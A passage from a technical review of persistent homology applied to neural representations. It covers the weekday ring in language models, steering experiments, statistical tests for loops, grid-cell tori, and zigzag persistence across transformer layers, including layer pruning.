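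Local intrinsic dimension, a simpler measurement, also detected the transition. It estimates how many independent directions a cloud of points spreads in around a typical point. In the transformer, it rose to 20–25 during memorisation and dropped to about 5 when the network generalised. The drop shows that the representation became compressed, but not what shape it took, since a ring, an open arc and a straight line all have dimension 1. Persistent homology can distinguish the ring from the other two. The comparison is slightly uneven because Tang and colleagues measured dimension on the transformer's second-layer states but obtained the main loop results from its starting vectors.

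None of these experiments removed the loop to see whether accuracy fell. The closest to a causal test was the Fourier analysis, in which Tang and colleagues measured accuracy after either keeping only the dominant frequencies in the network's outputs or excluding them. These accuracies tracked the onset of grokking, which is some evidence that the periodic structure matters. But the test changed frequencies in the outputs, not the loop that persistent homology detected. Tang and colleagues describe their use of persistent homology as observational.

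A missing loop is also weak evidence that a network isn't doing cyclic arithmetic. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, used persistent homology on networks trained to add modulo 59. They took groups of neurons that respond at the same frequency and made each of the $59^2$ input pairs a point. In the first layer of three of their four architectures, most clouds were filled discs, with no loop. If $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles of the two inputs, the disc has coordinates

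$$(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b).$$

Such a point lies at angle $(\theta_a+\theta_b)/2$, or directly opposite, so later layers can still recover the sum. A circle often appeared in later layers, and the fourth architecture began with a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Some clouds looked like discs even in the final outputs, but in every such case checked by hand, this was because persistent homology had missed a small hole.

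### The weekday ring

Language models also represent weekdays as a cycle, which was more surprising because nobody designed them to do so. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) trained or collected SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped SAE features with similar directions and looked at the activations each group reconstructed. In both models, one group arranged the days in calendar order around a circle, and another did the same for months.

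The points sat in clusters at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between adjacent days. To test for continuity, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The points for the early phrases shifted towards Sunday and those for the late ones towards Tuesday. The team took this as evidence that the circle represents time as continuous.

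Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, added evidence from steering, or changing activations while the model runs. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer, and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Moving the activation along this curve shifted the model's probability steadily from one day to the next in calendar order. Moving it in a straight line made the probability jump between days that aren't adjacent.

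However, the researchers observed only seven averages and used an interpolation formula to fill in the rest of the smooth curve. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether positions on the arcs between days have any meaning in the model.

### Seven regions around the ring

Gupta and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. They used 20 sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", with each of the seven days. As in the earlier steering work, they averaged the activations for each day and fitted a closed curve $\sigma(u)$ through the averages, where $u$ is the position around the ring. For a sentence about day $s$, whose average is $c_s$, they replaced the activation $a$ with

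$$x = a + \sigma(u) - c_s.$$

This moves the activation around the ring but keeps everything else specific to the sentence. They made the change at the weekday token in layer 2, so most of the network still processed it, and measured the effect at the end of the sentence.

Equal movements around the ring barely changed the output near each day but changed it rapidly between days, so the response looked like a staircase with seven steps. This contrast grew stronger from one layer to the next. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother response, which explains the result of Wurgaft and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues also found steps on the arithmetic prompts when they steered the weekday token at layer 2. A smooth response near the output shows that the last few layers convert position into probability gradually, but not that earlier layers use the positions between days.

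They then measured how strongly a small nudge to the layer-2 activation affects a late layer, at many points on and around the ring. Seven regions had low sensitivity, one at each day, and they extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. The table gives the ratio of sensitivity between days to sensitivity at the days.

| Model | Nudges along the ring | All directions combined | A random direction outside the ring's subspace |
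|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.71 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.68 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

Gupta and colleagues interpret low sensitivity as a sign that an activation resembles those the model normally produces, because earlier work found that activations from ordinary text lie in regions where small disturbances have little effect. They acknowledge that it's unclear how reliable this sign is. The differences for all directions combined are the most relevant to that interpretation, and they are modest, at 12% in Llama and essentially zero in GPT-2 XL. The larger differences for nudges along the ring mainly confirm the staircase, since a model that switches from Monday to Tuesday somewhere on the arc must be sensitive to movement there.

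They also considered whether the steps appear only because the output vocabulary contains seven separate day names. Removing those names from the output distribution weakened the pattern, but seven peaks remained.

### What might lie between two days

If the ring were continuous, the stretch from Monday to Tuesday might represent the time of day. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock hours. The hour affected the activation, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring. Inside the plane, they reproduced the early and late shifts that Engels and colleagues had seen. These shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts similar in size.

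Steering showed more clearly that the model's usable information about the time of day was off the ring. With prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the weekday activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push along the part of the early–late difference that lies off the ring moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

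The arcs might instead represent uncertainty between two days. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying how strongly each sentence favoured one day. When the two days were two or three apart, the activations formed two groups, one along each candidate day's spoke. Greater uncertainty moved the activations towards the centre of the ring, not around it. For days two apart, their average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while their distance from the nearest spoke hardly changed. Five other sets of phrasings, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern.

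This is good evidence that uncertainty doesn't spread activations around the ring, but it is weakest for adjacent days, the ones the disputed arcs connect. Their spokes were too close together for the two groups to separate cleanly. Gupta and colleagues also didn't steer the model to test whether movement along a spoke changes its confidence.

Lastly, Gupta and colleagues checked whether anything occupies the arcs in ordinary text. They took 32,799 web excerpts ending in a day name and recorded the layer-28 activation at that name. At first the arcs looked occupied, because activations for a single day had a typical scatter of 0.65 ring radii and neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. To separate the effect of the day from that of the surrounding text, they replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23,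 and seven distinct clusters appeared.

So context mostly shifts all seven days together without rotating them around the ring. The arcs between the days are nearly empty only once this shift is removed. The model processes the original activation, which includes the shift, so a full account would have to explain how later layers distinguish a Monday that context has shifted towards Tuesday from an actual Tuesday. This may not be difficult for them, because they also have access to the rest of the sentence.

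### Seven points and a filled circle

These studies found and traced the ring with principal component analysis and fitted curves, without computing a barcode. Even a long $H_1$ bar would not have established whether the ring is continuous, as a simple calculation shows.

If seven points are spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1, two points $k$ steps apart are at distance $2\sin(\pi k/7)$. This is 0.868 for neighbours, 1.564 for points two steps apart and 1.950 for points three steps apart. At scale 0.868, every point joins its neighbours and a loop appears. At 1.564, points two steps apart join, and each run of three neighbours becomes a filled triangle. These triangles form a band around the circle but leave the hole open, because the sides of a triangle surrounding the centre must span seven steps in total, and three sides of at most two steps each span only six. At 1.950, every pair joins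 and the loop disappears. *Vietoris-Rips Complexes of Regular Polygons* (2018) treats the general case of $n$ evenly spaced points, each joined to the nearest $k$ on either side.

On a circle of radius 1 densely filled with points, the loop appears almost immediately. It lasts until the scale reaches $\sqrt{3}$, the side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle, because this is the smallest such triangle that can surround the centre. Adamaszek and Adams (2015), in *The Vietoris-Rips complexes of a circle*, proved that the complex then takes the shapes of higher-dimensional spheres, none of which has an $H_1$ loop, before filling in completely.

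| | Seven evenly spaced points | Densely filled circle |
|---|---|---|
| Loop appears | 0.868 | near 0 |
| Loop disappears | 1.950 | 1.732 |
| Lifetime of the loop | 1.082 | about 1.732 |
| Finite $H_0$ bars | six, each of length 0.868 | all close to 0 |

Both loops last longer than the radius of the circle, so the usual rule of thumb would count both as genuine structure. This is correct, because both sets of points are arranged in a cycle. The seven-point loop is born later and comes with six long $H_0$ bars because the scale must grow large enough to connect its widely spaced points before a loop can form.

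Those signs are informative only if the cloud has many points per day. If we cut a filled ring into seven equal arcs and average the points in each, we get seven evenly spaced points at 0.967 of the original radius. Their barcode is almost the same as that of seven separate clusters, so we can't tell from a barcode computed from one average per day whether the gaps between days are empty.

With 20 activations per day, the difference would be clear. Seven tight clusters would still produce a loop at about 0.87, along with six long $H_0$ bars. The same 140 points would form a loop at 0.045 if spread evenly around the ring, and if spread at random, their largest gap would typically be about 0.25. Raw activations from web text would be harder to interpret, because shifts caused by context could blur the gaps and even fill the hole. A significance test would still be needed to determine whether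 a bar is longer than chance would produce.

Even a filled ring would show only that activations occur between the days. To show that those positions mean something, a researcher would have to find what varies along them and confirm that moving an activation changes the output accordingly, as in the time-of-day experiment. A loop's lifetime supports the claim that the activations are arranged in a cycle, but this further evidence is needed to show that the representation is continuous or that the model computes with the cycle.

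### Whether the model counts around the ring

Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle of weekdays to solve problems such as "Two days from Monday is". They replaced the weekday's position on the circle with another day's position and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. Later layers therefore use the plane containing the circle to identify the starting day, but the models could still do the addition in some other way.

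In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B appears to answer "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It handles weekdays and hours the same way. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from questions about months into ordinary sums, the model output the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month.

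Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18. Disabling these neurons cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. They respond with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, and not 7 or 12. At the position where the model gives its answer, a circle for the resulting day or month became reliably detectable only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition. The model therefore calculates with circles, but not with the weekday ring. This result covers one model and questions that count forwards, and other models may work differently.

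### Cyclic order without continuity

None of this shows that the ring is an illusion, and Gupta and colleagues don't claim that it is. The numbers in modular addition are also discrete, with none between 3 and 4. Yet in a network that adds modulo 197, their cyclic arrangement reflects the task exactly. Weekdays could likewise be useful as seven states with a definite order. When Llama answers a weekday question, most of the probability it doesn't put on the main answer goes to neighbouring days, so its behaviour does reflect the order.

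Language statistics offer a good explanation of how such a ring could form without a continuous variable. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observed that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. They proved that this symmetry produces a circle in word-embedding models, which learn a vector for each word from such statistics. Their predictions also matched large language models. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the result to any finite symmetry group. For months, the cyclic group of 12 elements is enough to produce the circle.

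That explanation also means that a ring can reflect patterns in text even if the model doesn't use it. GPT-2 has a weekday ring, but it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems that Engels and colleagues set, about as many as it would by guessing. Because the days are discrete, there is also no reason to expect that steering a model halfway from Monday to Tuesday will make it behave as if it were Monday night.

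## Loops that reappear when the data are resampled

A long $H_1$ bar from a single sample is weak evidence of a real loop, because random points produce loops too. If we scatter points at random over a filled square, the links between them enclose many small gaps, and each gap has its own bar. Most of these bars are short, but the longest of many can be long enough to suggest a real loop. If 500 such bars each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding some length, at least one will exceed it in about 39% of samples.

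Judging loops by bar length also favours those among widely spaced points. *Cycle Registration in Persistent Homology with Applications in Topological Bootstrap* (Reani and Bobrowski, 2021) gives an example in which a loop formed by three outliers has a longer bar than a small, densely sampled circle. Researchers have tried to correct for these problems by putting a confidence band on the persistence diagram, comparing the data with shuffled copies, and checking whether the same loop appears in a new sample.

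### Confidence bands

*Confidence sets for persistence diagrams* (Fasy, Lecci and colleagues, 2014) derives its main confidence bands from the stability theorem, which says that the error in a sample's diagram is at most the Hausdorff distance between the sample and the underlying shape. The shape is unknown, so the paper's subsampling method estimates this distance from the sample. It draws many small subsamples, measures how far each is from the full sample, finds the distance that only 5% of them exceed, and doubles it.

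If the result is $c$, then with roughly 95% confidence every bar longer than $2c$ reflects a feature of the shape. This confidence level holds for all the bars together, however many loops there are, because $c$ limits the error in the whole diagram. Shorter bars fall inside a band along the diagonal, and Fasy and colleagues count them as indistinguishable from noise, though they acknowledge that some may represent interesting structure.

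The method assumes that the points are independent draws from a distribution on a smooth, closed surface, with no outliers and no regions where the density falls to zero. It correctly found one significant loop in 500 points from a circle and both loops in 1,000 points from a curve shaped like eyeglasses. After Fasy and colleagues added a few outliers, it found no significant loops in either dataset. A version based on the estimated density of the points was robust to outliers, but missed one of the two eyeglass loops and failed on a circle with a sparsely sampled stretch. Chazal and Michel note that bands derived from the stability theorem are often conservative, so real loops may fall inside them.

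### Shuffled data

A researcher can instead scramble the data in a way that should destroy the structure of interest, repeat the whole analysis, and record the longest bar. If this is done 1,000 times and a bar in the original data is longer than every recorded bar, its loop is unlikely to be the kind that arises by chance in the scrambled data. Recording only the longest bar from each scramble corrects for testing many loops at once.

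This approach needs no assumptions about the shape, but its result depends on what the scrambling preserves. For example, shuffling each unit's activations across inputs keeps the unit's range of values but removes all correlations between units. Ordinary correlations can confine a point cloud to a few dimensions, so its bars may differ from those of the shuffled copies for that reason alone.

Both approaches also use only the numbers in the diagram to assess a loop. Reani and Bobrowski show that points from a torus and points from a sphere with two circles attached can produce similar diagrams. To tell whether the same loop has reappeared, we have to match loops by their location in the data.

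### Matching loops through the union of two samples

Let $X$ be the original sample and $Y$ a new one. Loops in the two samples usually share no points, so Reani and Bobrowski compare them inside the combined cloud $Z = X \cup Y$, whose complex contains the complexes for $X$ and $Y$ at every scale. They match a loop in $X$ with a loop in $Y$ if both surround the same hole in $Z$.

To do this across all scales, they use a technique called image persistence. It follows loops made from $X$'s links, but counts a loop as dead once triangles in $Z$ fill it, even if some of their corners come from $Y$. The resulting image bar $\tilde\gamma$ begins when a loop $\gamma$ is born in $X$ and ends no later than $\gamma$ does. A loop $\gamma$ in $X$ matches a loop $\delta$ in $Y$ if they have image bars $\tilde\gamma$ and $\tilde\delta$ such that

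$$\text{birth}(\gamma)=\text{birth}(\tilde\gamma),\quad \text{birth}(\delta)=\text{birth}(\tilde\delta),\quad \text{death}(\tilde\gamma)=\text{death}(\tilde\delta).$$

The rule assumes that loops appear and disappear one at a time, so equal deaths mean that the same triangle in $Z$ filled both. The rule is slightly looser than requiring the loops to be identical in $Z$. In one of Reani and Bobrowski's examples, a loop in $Y$ corresponds to the sum of two loops in $X$, and the rule matches the loop in $Y$ to one of those two.

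The algorithm works as follows:

1. Make a table with a column for each triangle in $Z$, in order of entry, and a row for each link. Put a 1 where the link is a side of the triangle and a 0 elsewhere.
2. Sort the rows so that $X$'s links come first, in order of entry, and all other links come last.
3. Go through the columns from left to right. If a column's lowest 1 is in the same row as an earlier column's lowest 1, add the earlier column to it, with 1 + 1 = 0. Repeat until the column is empty or its lowest 1 is in a row of its own.
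4. Discard every column whose lowest 1 belongs to a link outside $X$. Each remaining non-empty column describes a loop made entirely of $X$'s links. Its lowest 1 marks the link that completed the loop, and its triangle is the one that filled the loop in $Z$.
5. Do the same for $Y$, then match loops that have the same filling triangle, ignoring any that fill at the scale at which they form.

Reani and Bobrowski then score how good each match is. They use the Jaccard index $J$ of two bars, which is the length of their overlap divided by the length they cover together. The affinity of a match is

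$$\rho(\gamma,\delta)=J(\gamma,\tilde\gamma)\;J(\delta,\tilde\delta)\;J(\gamma,\delta).$$

The prevalence of $\gamma$ is its average affinity over $B$ new samples, where $\delta_i$ is its match in sample $i$ and a missing match counts as zero:

$$\text{prevalence}(\gamma)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\rho(\gamma,\delta_i).$$

For example, let $X$ be the earlier twelve points on a circle of radius 1, and let $Y$ be twelve points halfway between them. Both loops and both image bars last from 0.52 to 1.73, so the affinity is 1. If $Y$ also contains a point at the centre, the hole in $Z$ fills at scale 1. Two of the three factors then drop to 0.40, and the affinity falls to 0.16. Sparse sampling also lowers the affinity. If each sample has only four evenly spaced points, all on the circle, both loops last from 1.41 to 2, but the hole in $Z$ fills at 1.85, so the affinity is 0.55.

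When new data aren't available, Reani and Bobrowski use a topological bootstrap, drawing points at random from the original sample, with replacement, and adding a little Gaussian noise to each. An earlier proposal linked a series of resamples with zigzag persistence, but a loop missing from one resample couldn't be tracked through the whole series. Reani and Bobrowski compare each resample with the original instead, so one failed match only lowers the loop's average score across resamples.

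The union makes sense only if both samples lie in the same space with the same coordinates. Activations from one layer of one network meet this condition even when the inputs differ, but activations from two networks trained from different seeds do not, because their units have no natural correspondence. Prevalence therefore measures whether a loop reappears in new data, and applying it across seeds would first require aligning the two activation spaces.

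### Why frequency alone was not enough

Reani and Bobrowski first planned to score a loop by how often it had a match. They tried this on 1,000 points drawn uniformly from a filled square, which has no hole, and compared them with 100 further samples. Chance loops still had frequent matches, and the problem grew worse with larger samples. A large chance loop encloses a lot of area, so a new sample is likely to contain some loop that overlaps it. The matches for the most frequently matched loop had inconsistent shapes, which suggests that they were accidental.

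Affinity helps because the lifetimes of accidentally matched loops tend to agree poorly. In tests with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 uniform points, the prevalence of chance loops appeared to stay bounded as the sample grew. With 1,000 points from a torus, two loops had clearly higher prevalence than the rest, and they were the correct ones, one around the central hole and one around the tube.

The longest bars would also have identified the torus loops, so Reani and Bobrowski's harder test is more informative. They placed five clusters in a ring among uniform noise, which made up 30% or 70% of the 500 points. No bar stood out in the persistence diagram, but the loop through the clusters had the highest prevalence at both noise levels. Its lead was much smaller at 70%. Like the weekday ring, this loop consists of separate clusters, so high prevalence doesn't show that a representation is continuous.

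With samples of only 100 points, both real loops stood out when Reani and Bobrowski drew fresh points from the torus, but the loop around the tube was less prominent when they resampled the original 100. Resampling can't supply detail that the first sample missed. Prevalence also has no established threshold yet, because they left it to future work to calculate its distribution under pure noise, which is needed for p-values.

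### The torus in grid-cell recordings

The best-known neural example of a persistent torus comes from grid cells in rats, which are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell fires at many places that form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. Cells in the same module share the pattern's spacing and orientation but are offset from one another. Moving one full step along the pattern in either of two directions returns the whole module to the same state, so its states should form a torus. This torus is less predictable from the task than the circle in modular addition, because the floor itself isn't a torus.

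In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) recorded 7,671 cells in three rats and identified six grid-cell modules. For the open-field analysis they used 65 to 149 cells per module, excluding cells that also responded to head direction. They smoothed the firing rates, sampled them every 50 milliseconds, and kept the 15,000 most active moments. After standardising these and reducing them to six principal components, they selected 1,200 points from tightly connected neighbourhoods, partly to avoid outliers. They computed distances between points from the strength of these neighbourhood connections, not directly from firing rates.

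A torus should have one long $H_0$ bar because it is a single piece, two long $H_1$ bars for the loops around the hole and the tube, and one long $H_2$ bar for the void inside the surface. All six modules showed these four bars while the rats foraged in an open square. As a control, Gardner and colleagues shifted each cell's activity by its own random amount of time, which keeps the cell's firing pattern but breaks its coordination with other cells. They repeated the full analysis on 1,000 shifted versions of the data, and the four original bars were longer than any bar of the same dimension in the shifted versions. They call this cut-off a heuristic because the statistics of barcodes are not well established.

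The four bars also stood out when the rats ran on a wheel-shaped track that distorted the hexagonal pattern. The evidence from sleep was more mixed. Five of the six modules showed a torus in REM sleep, and four did in slow-wave sleep. One module, with 72 cells, showed no torus in either, perhaps because it had too few cells. Another lost its torus only in slow-wave sleep, but a subset of 69 cells that fire in bursts still showed it. Gardner and colleagues looked for this subset after finding no torus in the full module, although they had grouped the cells by the timing of their firing, not by their position on the torus.

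Barcodes alone couldn't show that the torus was the same one in each condition, or rule out a sphere with two circles attached. Gardner and colleagues therefore used the two $H_1$ loops to assign a pair of angles to each moment of activity, and found where on the torus each cell fired most. Nearly all cells had a single preferred position. Between the open square and the track, this position moved by 31.5° on average, against 135.8° after they shuffled the cells. In the modules that kept their torus, positions moved about as little between the open square and sleep. This is stronger evidence for the same torus than similar bars in each condition, because it compares where individual cells fire on it.

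*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* later reported the torus in head-fixed mice running on a wheel, using electrical recordings and calcium imaging. The cause of the torus is less settled. Gardner and colleagues take its survival during sleep as evidence that connections among the grid cells produce it, while di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, argue that neural oscillations play a key role in its appearance. Gardner and colleagues didn't test whether disrupting the torus impairs the rats' navigation.

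### Costs and failure modes

Matching loops takes a lot of computation because every comparison uses the union of two samples. A sample of 1,000 points can form 166 million triangles, while a union of 2,000 can form 1.3 billion, and the calculation has to run again for each resample. García-Redondo, Monod and Song developed a faster method in *Fast Topological Signal Identification and Persistent Cohomological Cycle Matching* (2022). It uses cohomology, an equivalent way of computing the same bars, and also handles data in which several loops appear or disappear at once. They report making around ten comparisons between samples of thousands of points within minutes on a standard computing cluster. *Efficient Betti Matching Enables Topology-Aware 3D Segmentation via Persistent Homology* (2024) gives a fast matching method for three-dimensional images, but the method doesn't apply directly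 to clouds of activations.

Even the faster method can fail in high dimensions. *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (2023) tested it on a noisy circle in 50 dimensions, using ordinary Euclidean distance. The method was about 450 times slower than the paper's spectral approach, so the test used only three resamples. At a noise level of 0.1, the true loop was the only one with a match in all three. At 0.2, the true loop had no matches, so its prevalence was zero. If the circle has radius 1 and the noise level is the standard deviation in each coordinate, two noisy copies of the same point at 0.2 are typically about 2 apart, the same distance as between opposite points on the circle.

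Language-model activations usually have many more than 50 dimensions, so this result matters for applying prevalence to them. Reani and Bobrowski tested only simulated data, and García-Redondo and colleagues demonstrated their method on biomedical and astrophysical images and video. Malhotra and colleagues resampled language-model activations in their fine-tuning study but did not match individual loops.

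The bootstrap also assumes that points are independent, which tokens from the same text usually are not. Suppose a cloud contains 10,000 tokens from ten equally long texts, and a loop comes from just one of them. If we resample individual tokens, every resample will almost certainly contain many tokens from that text, so the loop will seem robust. If we resample whole texts, that text, and the loop with it, will be missing from about 35% of resamples. For data with this kind of dependence, *Statistical embedding* (2021) recommends a block bootstrap, which resamples groups of related points together.

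Resampling also can't correct a bias in how the researcher chose the inputs. If a layer's activations would normally fill a disc, but none of the chosen prompts produce activations near its centre, the cloud will have a hole. Every resample will have the same hole, so the loop around it will have high prevalence. Only prompts chosen in a different way could fill the hole.

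## Structure that lasts across layers and across tokens

In a language model, each token's state passes through a stack of layers, and each position in a text can draw on earlier positions. This ordering lets a researcher keep the network and the data fixed and ask how long a structure lasts across layers or tokens. Such persistence is easy to misread, since a structure may last through a layer only because the layer changes the token's state very little.

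### Following a loop from layer to layer

*Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (Gardinazzi, Viswanathan et al., 2025) treats a model's layers as snapshots of a moving cloud of points. The researchers feed the model many prompts and record its state in each layer at the prompt's last token, the only token whose state can depend on the whole prompt. Every layer then has the same points, one per prompt, in different positions.

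At each layer, the method links every prompt to its four nearest neighbours, then fills in triangles and higher-dimensional shapes as in a Vietoris–Rips complex. Only the order of the distances matters, so the links stay the same if a layer multiplies all the distances by ten. The disadvantage is that a prompt far from all the others still gets four links.

Prompts gain and lose neighbours between layers, so the complexes aren't nested. Zigzag persistence gets round this by inserting, between each pair of adjacent layers, the complex of everything the two have in common:

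$$K_1 \supseteq K_1 \cap K_2 \subseteq K_2 \supseteq K_2 \cap K_3 \subseteq K_3 \supseteq \cdots$$

A loop counts as the same loop in two adjacent layers if links that both layers share enclose the same hole in each. The table shows the links among five prompts, A to E, in four layers and omits their links to other prompts.

| Complex | Links | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | AB, BC, CD | none |
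| Shared by 1 and 2 | AB, BC, CD | none |
| Layer 2 | AB, BC, CD, DE, EA, DA | A–B–C–D |
| Shared by 2 and 3 | AB, BC, CD, DE, EA | A–B–C–D–E |
| Layer 3 | AB, BC, CD, DE, EA | A–B–C–D–E |
| Shared by 3 and 4 | AB, BC, CD, DE, EA | A–B–C–D–E |
| Layer 4 | AB, BC, CD, DE, EA, AC, DA | none, because triangles fill it |

The loop is born in layer 2 and dies in layer 4. In layer 2 it runs through four prompts, and D, E and A form a filled triangle beside it. In layer 3 the link DA is gone and the loop runs through E. The method counts this as the same loop because the longer route through E already existed in layer 2 and enclosed the same hole. If E's links had appeared only in layer 3, the links shared by the two layers would have formed no loop, and the method would have recorded a death and a new birth.

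To summarise thousands of these records, Gardinazzi and colleagues define inter-layer persistence:

$$\mathcal{Z}(\ell, i) = \frac{\text{number of loops alive at every layer from } \ell \text{ to } i}{\text{number of loops alive at layer } \ell}.$$

They then average it over all the other layers $i$, giving each a weight of $|\ell - i|^{\alpha}$. A negative $\alpha$ emphasises nearby layers, so the average detects loops that last only a few layers. A positive $\alpha$ emphasises distant layers, so the average detects long-lived loops. If the loop in the table is the only one, the average for layer 2 is 0.40 when $\alpha = -1$ and 0.17 when $\alpha = 2$.

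In a small demonstration of what a meaningful loop looks like, Gardinazzi and colleagues gave Mistral 7B twelve prompts asking what month comes four months after a given month, and linked each prompt to its two nearest neighbours. At the token naming the month, a loop lasted from layer 5 to 14. At the last token, where the model has to answer, a different loop lasted from layer 21 to 32. The second loop fits Feucht and colleagues' finding that the answer's circle appears late in Llama-3.1-8B. The two loops come from separate point clouds, though, so the method can't show whether the first gives rise to the second.

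### Loops as markers of position

In the main experiments, the individual loops have no such meaning. A graph that links each of $N$ points to its $k$ nearest neighbours can contain up to about $(k-1)N$ independent loops, as Hu and Ghelichi (2026) note in *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN*, which applies the same method to a different kind of model. For 500 prompts and four neighbours, the limit is about 1,500 loops. Gardinazzi and colleagues chose four neighbours because that value produced the most holes of any from 1 to 15.

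Most of these loops presumably arise by chance, as they would among any scattered points, but they still serve as markers. A loop survives when the prompts around it stay neighbours, so a long average lifetime means that prompts keep their relative positions from layer to layer.

They studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, each with 32 layers. The prompts came from four datasets: a standard set of sentences labelled by sentiment, a general text collection called the Pile, mathematical problems, and computer code. They split 8,000 prompts from each dataset into 16 subsets of 500 and repeated the analysis on each subset. From the results they distinguish four phases:

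1. In the early layers, many loops appear and soon disappear, so prompts are changing neighbours quickly.
2. Loops born in the middle layers are the most likely to last.
3. From the middle to the late layers, fewer short-lived loops appear, and the persistence of short-lived loops levels off at its highest value. The model seems to make small adjustments to an arrangement that is already in place.
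4. In the last two or three layers, new loops appear in large numbers and persistence drops, perhaps because the model is preparing its output.

The evidence for the second phase needs some care. When $\alpha = 2$, inter-layer persistence peaks in the middle layers, but the averaging would produce a peak there even if all layers were equally stable. A middle layer is at most about 16 layers from any other, while the first and last layers are up to 31 away, and few loops last that long. If every layer of a 32-layer model had the same number of loops and 80% of them survived each step between layers, the average would be 0.09 in the middle and 0.02 at either end.

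The evidence for the third phase is stronger. With $\alpha = -1$, the same calculation gives 0.48 in the middle and 0.40 at the ends, a much smaller difference. The measured curve also keeps rising into the second half of the network instead of peaking halfway. A direct count of births and deaths in Llama 3 also shows that long-lived loops tend to appear after the first half.

The phases looked broadly similar in three larger Llama models, the biggest with 70 billion parameters, and across datasets, though code produced fewer short-lived loops in the middle layers. The phases also appeared when Gardinazzi and colleagues removed the shorter links at each layer, which broke the graph into about 500 connected pieces. The curves for the pieces and for the loops were both much like the original.

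The control experiment used prompts with their tokens shuffled, which keeps the words but destroys the meaning. In Llama 3, inter-layer persistence then fell in the second half of the network. The births of short-lived loops hardly changed. So the late stability depends partly on coherent text, while the rapid rearrangement in the early layers seems to happen regardless of meaning.

### Removing the layers where structure persists

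If the layers in the third phase only make small adjustments, a model should be able to do without some of them. Gardinazzi and colleagues tested this by removing five adjacent layers at a time and measuring accuracy on WinoGrande, a benchmark in which the model must decide which of two things a sentence refers to. Removing early layers brought accuracy close to chance. Removing layers after the middle had little effect, except that accuracy dropped again when the last few were removed.

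They then turned the observation into a pruning rule that removes every layer whose inter-layer persistence for short-lived loops, measured on the Pile, is within 10% of the maximum. They compared it with two earlier methods, which remove the layers that change the activations least according to a similarity score. For any given number of layers to remove, the two earlier methods chose the same ones. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with four options each.

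| Model | Layers removed, zigzag rule | Layers removed, similarity | Full model | Zigzag rule | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20–27 | 21–28 | 45.74 | 37.38 | 43.95 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20–28 | 20–28 | 65.07 | 53.44 | 53.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 20–29 | 19–28 | 62.40 | 53.17 | 38.20 |

The largest differences in the table come from a single layer at each end of the block. In Mistral, the zigzag rule kept layer 19 and removed layer 29, while the similarity methods did the opposite, and the zigzag rule scored 15 points higher on MMLU. In Llama 2, a similar swap left the zigzag rule more than six points behind. Across all six benchmarks reported, the two approaches chose different layers in 15 comparisons, and the zigzag rule did better in eight of them, which is about what we would expect if the two were equally good.

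A simpler measure, the share of each prompt's four nearest neighbours that stay the same in the next layer, might select the same layers. Gardinazzi and colleagues report no comparison with it, so it's hard to say what the topology adds.

The layers aren't strictly redundant either. Removing 8 to 11 of the 32 layers lowered WinoGrande scores by 6 to 11 points. Scores on HellaSwag, where the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, fell by 14 to 26 points. Mistral dropped from 62.83 to 36.67 on that test, where guessing would score 25. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that removing these layers lowers scores less than removing the early ones.

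The pruning experiment is one of the few cases in which researchers removed something and measured the effect. The result runs against the usual reading of persistence as a sign of importance, since structure lasted longest through layers that mattered less. A transformer layer adds its output to the state it receives, so an arrangement of prompts persists unless the layer's contribution is large enough to disturb it. The arrangement may still be essential to the final answer, but testing that would require disturbing the arrangement while leaving the layers alone, which the experiment didn't do.

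### Related measurements during fine-tuning and in a model for tables

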